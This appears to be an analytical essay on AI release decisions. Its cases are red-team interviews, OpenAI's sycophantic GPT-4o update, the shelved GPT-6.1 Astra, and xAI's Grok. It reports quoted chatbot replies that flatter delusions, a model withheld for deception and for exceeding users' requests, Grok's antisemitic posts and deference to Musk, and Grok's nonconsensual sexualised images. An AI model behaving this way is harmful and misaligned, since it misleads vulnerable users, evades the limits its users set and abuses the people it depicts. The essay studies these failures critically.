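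Two participants said their superiors wanted the "blue team", the engineers who defend the system, to beat the testers attacking it. One recalled that on the fifth day of testing the boss "had already subtly hinted that we needed to let the blue team win", to avoid trouble later. The other had tested weather-forecasting software with a team that broke in through a back door, paused the sensors that fed the AI system and generated false disaster warnings with entertaining touches. The leaders who reviewed the warnings thought they might make good social media promotion. The leaders became furious and ordered the attacks to stop only after it emerged that the flaw lay in the system's architecture and that the defenders couldn't fix it.

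The weather case is a reason not to expect too much from direct experience. The leaders saw the system's failure for themselves and took it for an advertisement. They realized it was serious when they learned what it would cost, and then they stopped the test. A tester sitting beside them might have explained sooner how a false storm warning could harm people who believed it, but this tester's account gives no reason to think the leaders would have welcomed the explanation.

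Testers often had little standing to argue. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience in the work, so many would have had little time to develop the tacit knowledge that makes a tester's unease worth listening to. One exception was the tester whose boss had hinted at the result, who also described using ChatGPT to produce many variants of false information for attacks, after which the red team began to lead the exercises.

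Managers also influenced the findings by deciding what testers looked for. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords and checked whether a bot that commented on users' posts would produce them. An outside expert on a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. A leader who reads that such a bot passed its tests learns only that it avoided those words, not whether it would encourage a delusion. An e-commerce employee said the aim of compliance was to avoid regulators' attention by being only the second-worst company on AI safety. By contrast, a team that built a therapy chatbot arranged for a human counsellor to support test users who showed signs of distress.

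These interviews can't show how common any of this is. Ren and colleagues found participants through social networks and asked them to recommend others, which tends to bring in people with similar experiences. Five of the 17 were university researchers, who don't report to an executive with a product to launch. Both accounts of bosses favouring the blue team came from employees of outside testing firms, whose clients may resent bad news more than an employer would, or find it easier to stop the work. Some of the products, such as an app for trying on clothes and makeup, have little in common with a frontier model. Ren and colleagues interviewed only people involved in the testing, not the senior leaders, who might have had sound reasons for ending an exercise.

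### Sending findings to the board unedited

To keep managers from softening findings, *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes that a board committee commission a red team and hear its findings directly. Management may correct factual errors but "may not delete, soften, or rewrite findings", and its response goes in a separate document. The red team can't have a financial interest in the plan going ahead. If someone refuses it access to information, it reports the refusal as a finding.

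Janssen designed this to test the assumptions behind a company's AI strategy, such as whether a supplier will still exist in five years, not to test a model's answers. But the rule about editing could easily be applied to model testing too. Under it, Gennai could have corrected the reviewers' inaccurate assumptions and added risks of her own in a separate response, but she could not have removed their recommendation. Anthropic already does part of this when it sends the chief executive colleagues' criticisms of a Risk Report along with the report itself, though the board normally hears of the decision afterwards.

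Giving directors unedited findings has drawbacks. A large red team can produce thousands of transcripts, so someone must still choose which ones directors see, and a good manager would add how often such failures happen. Testers can also be wrong, and part-time directors may be less able to notice than the manager who would have edited the findings. Janssen's separate response partly addresses these problems by letting the board read the manager's objections next to the original findings. But it can't make the board act, and a board as worried about ChatGPT as Google's executives were might have approved Bard even after reading the reviewers' own words.

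Janssen says the design still needs testing in real organisations, and suggests exercises in which boards review an AI strategy with and without the red team's material. Researchers could study model release decisions in a similar way, by giving some directors the testers' unedited conversations and others a manager's summary of the same failures. Both groups would see the failure rates, and the researchers would compare how many in each group vote to delay.

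## OpenAI releases a flattering GPT-4o against its testers' impressions, 2025

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's most experienced testers felt that a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its test scores and user ratings were good. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing it because it flattered people absurdly. This is the best-documented conflict between hands-on judgment and metrics at an AI company, since OpenAI explained its decision within a week and many employees later talked to reporters.

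### Emails to the chief executive

The first signs came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other leaders received an influx of puzzling emails from users, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The users said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this got the new behaviour "on our radar".

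These emails gave Altman more direct experience of the failure than a test score would have. But they were users' descriptions of their conversations, and the conversations themselves might have been more alarming. An ecstatic email about the universe is also easy to mistake for praise of the product. Altman evidently found the messages odd enough to investigate, but it is unclear what the lieutenants learned or whether they told the people preparing the next update.

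They would have struggled to find out how common such conversations were. OpenAI's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

Some OpenAI staff had seen the danger years earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She was worried about Replika, an app for creating AI companions that ran on OpenAI's model. Some colleagues shared her concern, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

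### How user ratings weakened the restraint on flattery

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of answers that score well. Each score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

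An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if the primary signal itself does not change. Suppose training combines the two signals like this, where *w* is the weight on user ratings:

total reward = (1 − *w*) × primary signal + *w* × user-rating signal

A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight *w* of 0.1 in the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If *w* is 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Once *w* exceeds one third, training teaches the model to flatter, even though the frank answer still scores higher on the primary signal.

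The real process used more than two signals, and the ratings may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, said the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

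Training on users' ratings is particularly risky. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. For example, a user who has just described a business idea is a biased judge of whether the reply was too kind.

### What OpenAI knew when it decided

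Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users. A version known internally as HH stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's other evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, also generally looked good.

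Before the full release, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran a vibe check on HH. A member said the team found that HH felt off.

No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, so the company had no score to check the testers' impressions against. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy. Its Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

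Lambert estimates that OpenAI checks something like hundreds of signals before a release. A few testers' unease must have looked weak against that many favourable results. But the results were less independent than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained HH partly to earn a thumbs-up from users, and its A/B tests measured, among other things, how often users gave one. A good result on that measure mainly confirmed that the training had worked and was little evidence that the model was good for people.

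How often users returned has a similar weakness as a measure, because people may come back to a chatbot that flatters them as well as to one that helps them. OpenAI had some reason to be wary of it. In the autumn of 2024, its researchers and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run a month-long study in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The participants who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The study suggests that rising use is a poor indicator of users' wellbeing, though it does not show that heavy use caused harm, because lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more.

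Of the checks in this list, only the testers' judgment did not depend on user approval or an existing test for the fault.

### Did anyone call it sycophancy?

OpenAI and some of its employees disagree about how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

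Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more damaging account. The Model Behavior team thought HH was too inclined to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

Both accounts could be accurate. Over-the-top validation is a matter of tone, and it is also what most people mean by sycophancy. The testers may have complained about tone in the formal review and called it sycophancy among themselves. If so, OpenAI's statement would describe the review accurately but leave out part of what its staff knew.

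OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague, because overruling a vague warning looks better than overruling a specific one. The employees were speaking months after HH had failed in public, and may have remembered being more precise than they were. Three people are unlikely to have imagined a Slack channel, but its timing also matters, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no date for it, mentioning it just before they describe the release. The messages would probably settle the question.

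How bad the decision was depends on what the decision makers heard. If they heard only that the model felt off, they had to weigh an unexplained impression against a lot of data. If someone told them that HH flattered people, they knew it was breaking one of OpenAI's own written rules. The testers may also have been specific in a channel that the decision makers never saw.

### Who had used HH and who approved it

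The testers had direct experience of HH but evidently could not stop its release. It is less clear who could have. OpenAI writes only that "we decided to launch the model". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and Altman announced it, but this doesn't prove that either man gave the final approval. The Georgetown Law brief, written by four former federal technology officials, lists who authorised the release among its open questions.

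Turley had come from Dropbox and Instacart, and specialised in making products people wanted to use. In early 2023 OpenAI hired a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, which Turley says was controversial. Researchers had previously cared whether a demonstration was impressive and saw little reason to count users. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team, and HH did well on it.

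The public record does not show how much Turley, Altman or any other executive had used HH before its release. Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", but he may have formed that opinion by using the model or repeated what the product team told him.

Using the model more might not have helped OpenAI's leaders notice its sycophancy. Lambert suggests that many people at leading laboratories don't see what average users see, because they use carefully written prompts or special versions of a model. Sycophancy is also unusually hard to notice for the person being flattered. The users in the A/B test liked HH. An executive who describes a plan to a sycophantic chatbot enjoys hearing that the plan is brilliant, and may well conclude that the model has become more perceptive.

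An executive could get around this by proposing something obviously terrible. Members of the public thought of that almost immediately.

### Three days in public

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In a more worrying case cited by Georgetown Law, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user said that after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT began insisting they were a divine messenger.

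By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The teams responsible for ChatGPT met in an improvised war room the same day. They concluded that training had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

The reversal was quick and damaging. It fits the idea that leaders become more cautious once they see a failure, because the complaints showed them the model's actual words. The A/B test could show that more people preferred HH, but not what HH said to a person who had stopped taking medication. On social media, anyone at OpenAI could read the worst answers in full.

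But, as with Bing, the complaints also embarrassed the company publicly, so the timing is not enough to tell the effect of reading the answers apart from the effect of bad publicity.

### Back to the March version

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version it had released in late March and described as having "more balanced responses". But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August.

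HH was public for only a few days, so it can't have caused most of the harm attributed to ChatGPT that year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and killed himself in April. ChatGPT had periodically suggested a crisis line but had also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. After Raine's parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations.

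OpenAI's choice of GG suggests that it withdrew HH as a narrow response to a conspicuous failure. HH was so flattering that users joked about it, and OpenAI removed it within days. GG was also flattering, but less so, and it had abilities the company wanted to keep. It stayed in use. It is unclear whether Model Behavior had objected to GG in March. If it hadn't, its vibe checks may be better at catching a sudden change than a fault that grows a little with each update.

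### The case for releasing HH

The people who decided to release the model did not know how it would turn out, though the decision looks foolish in hindsight. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' impressions.

The best defence of the release is that models frequently seem strange to people who know them well, and a vague impression is often a false alarm. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which many programmers considered worse than its predecessor because of its odd behaviour, although its faults were minor. Lambert writes that trying to work out what is wrong with a model can feel like inventing symptoms for yourself, and that "relying on qualitative judgments feels risky". HH might have been a better assistant for most tasks and unsuitable only for personal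 reflection and debate. A company that held back every model someone disliked would release very little, and would sometimes leave a worse model in use.

The testers' impressions deserved more or less weight depending on how often such warnings prove right, and no company has published that figure. If, for example, one update in 20 had a serious behavioural fault, and testers objected whenever they felt uneasy, which happened with 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones, they would object to 40 faulty updates and 190 sound ones out of 1,000. Only about 17% of their objections would be right.

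Even with these numbers, ignoring the testers could be a mistake. If an objection has a 17% chance of being right, a delay that would expose the fault is worthwhile whenever a bad release would do more than about six times as much harm as the delay. Delaying this update would probably have done little harm. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not plan to announce it in advance, so no customers were waiting for a promised launch. A bad release would reach hundreds of millions of people.

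OpenAI could also have tested the testers' complaint before deciding whether to launch HH. Staff could have written a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes a bad plan or expresses a delusion, then compared the answers from HH and GG. Public datasets for testing sycophancy already existed. The comparison would have tested whether the testers had noticed a real difference between the models, though it would not have shown that GG was itself too flattering.

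Lambert blames OpenAI for relying too heavily on its data, and quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right". That is a useful warning to check whether the data measure the right thing. But as a claim about how often anecdotes are right, it has the same problem as the testers' record, because people retell the times when a hunch was right and the data were wrong, and seldom hear about a model that seemed wrong to its testers and then worked well.

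### What OpenAI promised to change

A week after the release, OpenAI said that launching the model had been "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. Its most important promise was to let testers' bad impressions block a launch even when A/B results were good. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a launch, as it already did with other safety risks.

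The company also promised to give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions and to evaluate models for sycophancy before release. In some cases, volunteers would first try a model in an "alpha" phase and give direct feedback. OpenAI would improve its A/B tests, check more carefully whether models follow the Model Spec, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

In its promise about testers' impressions, OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, how serious their concern must be or whether anyone can overrule them. Without these details, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is keeping its word. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

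GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It still could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, although OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

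After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. Another 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed what the company called potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

These figures describe users, not the model's failure rate. Some of the 560,000 would have shown the same signs whatever chatbot they used, and ChatGPT may have answered many of them well. The estimate also came after HH was gone, so it doesn't measure the harm HH did. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because by some estimates 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

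The estimate helps explain why informal use had revealed so little. Someone who read the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen users would have only about an even chance of finding anyone with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The emails to Altman, by contrast, came from users who wrote because something extraordinary had happened.

### Code Orange

Six months after HH, OpenAI was again under pressure to please users. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

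That same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would make ChatGPT friendlier again. Some users had complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. Users would be able to choose the chatbot's personality.

Turley had overseen the HH update and remembered thinking during the war-room meeting that the company needed to fix it fast. If a vivid failure made leaders permanently cautious about its cause, he should have been wary of a target based on daily use. The memo is weak evidence that he wasn't, because a company can attract users by making its product more useful, and letting people choose a warmer tone doesn't require the model to endorse their delusions. He may also have believed that the new sycophancy tests would catch any repeat. But the target rewarded the same behaviour that had made HH look like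 a success.

### Has OpenAI blocked a launch on its testers' impressions?

OpenAI has since cancelled at least one launch because of how a model behaved. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. This was a change from early 2025, when OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress than to stop launches.

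Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra did not test the harder part of OpenAI's promise, which was to block a launch over testers' impressions even when the numbers supported it. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting what it had done. OpenAI therefore had numbers to justify the cancellation. In April 2025, only the testers' impressions had counted against launching GPT-4o, and there is no publicly known case of OpenAI blocking a model in that situation.

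The Model Behavior team may have rejected a candidate privately, since engineers build many for each update and people outside the company might never hear about a rejection. OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with each big launch. If it recorded the testers' doubts there and explained how it had weighed them against user ratings, that would be much better evidence than a general promise.

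The Japanese incident tracker 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what") summarises seven lawsuits filed in California on 6 November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had killed themselves. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. This seems to refer to the model's first release in May 2024. If so, and if the plaintiffs can prove it, OpenAI had already overruled internal warnings before it overruled its testers in 2025. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them.

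Later suits mostly concern harm to users and what OpenAI told the public. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a claim that a lack of safeguards let ChatGPT deepen the delusions of a man with bipolar disorder. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman under consumer protection laws, alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. These accusations don't establish how OpenAI now treats its testers' impressions.

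### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 because he thought the company was still too careless. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable.

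Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working and did not blame them, but he wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote.

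A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson's main example was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, so his resignation is not direct evidence about vibe checks or sycophancy. But his criticism also applies to how OpenAI handled HH. In its account of that episode, OpenAI conceded that its tests would not catch everything, and said that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems, which it would keep moving quickly to fix. Fixing problems after release can work tolerably well when a chatbot praises a soggy cereal cafe, because users notice within hours and the company can restore the old version in a day. It works much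 less well for people who write to the chief executive to say that ChatGPT has explained the universe to them, because they don't know anything is wrong.

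## Elon Musk tests and corrects Grok himself, 2025–2026

Elon Musk can see users' complaints about Grok, the chatbot made by his AI company, xAI, directly on his social network, X. Anyone there can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. When users criticise a reply, Musk often responds personally, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites two people who said that Musk was constantly at xAI's offices after leaving his government role in May 2025, and sometimes slept there.

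Probably few other chief executives have seen as much of their own model's behaviour as Musk has. Yet Fortune (2025) noted that Grok had fewer guardrails than some of its competitors, which suggests that direct experience does not lead to caution by itself.

Musk saw a skewed sample of Grok's answers. Many reached him through complaints, and people who follow him closely probably complain more about left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

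### One answer, changed overnight

In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. The Daily Beast reports that Grok cited the World Economic Forum and government assessments, and argued that polarisation makes other threats harder for the West to deal with. On 10 July Musk wrote, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning," according to Latin Times (2025). WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok then began to answer the same question with low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's.

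Neither answer could be objectively marked right or wrong. The first was debatable, but Grok had given reasons and sources for it, and Musk treated it as a failure because he disagreed with it. He had reacted similarly in June, when Grok said that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support that claim, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

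It is unclear what Musk told his engineers to do in July. There is no evidence that anyone wrote fertility into Grok's instructions, and a more general change could have produced the new answer. Musk had also named Democratic state judges and empathy as threats to civilisation, so even people who knew his views might not have guessed which answer he wanted.

Musk had some grounds for thinking that Grok needed correcting. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) mentions studies in which most major chatbots leaned left on political questions. But xAI replaced one contestable answer with another that Musk favoured, whereas a neutral answer to a question about threats would set out several possible ones.

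### Forty-one other questions

Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to change a chatbot's answers, but the same prompt applies to every conversation, so a line that corrects one answer can also affect answers to unrelated questions.

The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using the different system prompts that xAI had adopted since May. According to a passage from the newspaper quoted by FlowingData, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right by 11 July, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. That leaves at most about six answers that did not move.

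Some changes were abrupt. Grok's answer on the number of genders went from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two by 11 July, when the earlier idea was described as "subjective fluff". Heise reports that answers had also swung sharply left for a few days after an emergency update, before xAI reversed it. A version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

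The reporters recreated the old prompts themselves, so the answers may differ from those that users saw on X, where Grok's input also includes the surrounding posts. The test used only 41 questions, and judging whether an answer has moved left or right involves some interpretation. But the test is good evidence that the prompts affected far more than the answers Musk had complained about, and not always in the direction he wanted.

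Anyone who checked only the question about civilisation would have thought the correction had worked, and someone who tried a handful of others could easily have missed a rare side effect. Musk could not realistically test hundreds of questions by hand each time he disliked an answer, but a computer could run the same set before and after every edit.

### Sixteen hours in July

Two days before Musk promised to fix the answer about civilisation, xAI had shut Grok off on X because it was praising Hitler. Musk had announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that, within days, xAI published a system prompt that told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided it could substantiate them.

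On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic replies. It called itself "MechaHitler", and when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", it named Adolf Hitler, according to Maginative (2025).

xAI (2025) blamed a change to the software that feeds Grok its instructions. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update accidentally added a set of old instructions that the company had stopped using. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and disabled Grok on X at 3:13 pm, about 16 hours after the update. They then experimented with the instructions to find out which ones caused the behaviour, and identified three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

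A reviewer might have approved any of these instructions on its own. But in a thread where people were already posting hatred of Jews, a reply that matched their tone, kept them engaged and was allowed to give offence was likely to be antisemitic. The harm depended on how the instructions combined with each other and with users' posts, so nobody could have found it by trying a few ordinary questions.

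xAI had an interest in finding a narrow technical cause, and outsiders can't check its experiments. Before the company published its explanation, thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, doubted that the published line about political incorrectness could have done this alone, and suspected that xAI had also retrained the model. xAI's account partly answers this by blaming a longer list of instructions, and it denies that the underlying model was involved. However, the published prompt already encouraged politically incorrect claims before the accidental update, and xAI temporarily withdrew that line as well. It restored it on 15 July.

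The company also says it tests changes to Grok before release, including by red teaming and by trying the system prompt on the range of personalities found on X. It did not explain whether the 7 July update had passed these tests or skipped them. Afterwards, it reran the posts that had triggered Grok's bad responses and added more pre-release checks.

According to xAI, the fault affected only Grok's replies on X. An executive who tested the model in the separate Grok app that night would not have seen the fault.

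### What Musk learned from editing the prompt

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports Musk's first explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours working on the system prompt himself, trying to solve the problem, and that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" Grok and "mechahitler". He concluded that too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation model, which xAI trains before adding instructions, and said that the next version should be much better.

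This is unusually clear evidence of a chief executive learning from direct experience. Musk found out by trying that a few sentences of instructions could not give Grok the political character he wanted without side effects. He might have found a summary less convincing. But he wanted a stronger tool instead of deciding to correct fewer answers. He had already proposed one in June, when he planned to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and retrain Grok on the result (Atlanta Black Star, 2025). Retraining would probably have more side effects than a prompt, and they would be harder to reverse, since xAI can delete a bad sentence from a prompt in an afternoon.

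The next model, Grok 4, had two new problems within days. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found jokes about the previous week's scandal and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion on certain subjects, it sometimes looked up Musk's first. AFP asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and Grok reviewed Musk's posts before replying. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so tried to align itself with the company (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI added a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

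Employees may also anticipate what the owner wants. In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that a new employee had added the instruction and that the company removed it once people objected. He also said that "Elon was not involved at any point." If his account is correct, the employee shielded Musk from an unwelcome answer without a complaint from him.

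Musk's corrections have had limited success, even by his own standards. In 2025, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told The New York Times, "Every day you see Grok completions that are critical of Elon." Grok was still criticising Musk in November 2026, this time for the company he kept on X, according to *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026).

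### The image generator

With political answers, Musk was mainly objecting to what Grok said. With images, he reportedly objected to what it refused to make.

In *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, a CNN report from January 2026, Gold describes a meeting at which Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. The meeting took place a few weeks before users flooded X with sexualised images of real people. This account comes from one anonymous source with knowledge of xAI, who added that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring". A second anonymous source said that staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content, including with Musk himself. xAI sent CNN an automated reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". Musk's public remarks are at least consistent with the first source's account.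 In August 2025 he promoted Grok's "spicy mode" by pointing out that such material had helped earlier technologies, like VHS, succeed.

Two other people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two people said that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at rivals such as OpenAI. That team's job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, so the figure doesn't show how many people were checking images. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving, but their reasons are not known. Musk, X and xAI did not respond to The Washington Post's detailed questions.

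One anonymous employee who worked on the image generator said that requests to "undress" someone had been common since the spring, and estimated from memory that Grok complied with about 90% of them. If this account is even roughly right, people inside the company had direct experience of the failure for more than six months before the scandal.

In December 2025 xAI made the editing tools available to everyone on X. By the end of the month, users were replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to put the women in bikinis. The nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Of the images with people in them, 53% showed someone in minimal clothing such as underwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate later estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

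Musk tried the feature himself. He asked Grok to put his head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini and called the result "perfect", according to Masnick and Bode. Futurism's *Buck Stopper* reports that when someone compared the craze with an earlier fashion for AI cartoons, Musk answered "Way funnier".

Musk's test could not have shown him the problem, because he was editing a picture of himself. The same image of a woman who had not agreed to it would be abusive, but the model's output would look much the same. To see the failure, he would have needed to know who was in the picture and whether they had consented, or to hear from somebody like Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of his children. In a CBS interview quoted by Landers, Cuevas and Craig, she said that Grok confirmed she did not consent, promised to stop and then kept producing more explicit images of her. St. Clair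 is suing xAI and was in a custody dispute with Musk.

Musk later said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This may have been true, but it didn't address images of children in bikinis or sexual poses. His not having seen such images is also weak evidence about what Grok had produced. If 23,000 of 3 million sexualised images appeared to show children, someone who looked at 100 of the 3 million at random would have only about a 54% chance of seeing one that did.

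Musk and his testers also could not legally have tried to make such images before release. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Landers and colleagues that American law has no exception for research or testing that produces illegal images of children. Companies must therefore learn about this failure in other ways. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that a company can scan uploaded photographs for children and make the model more careful when it finds one, although this slows the system down and causes some mistaken refusals. xAI could also have legally tested the undressing of adults on photographs of consenting employees.

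### Restrictions in stages

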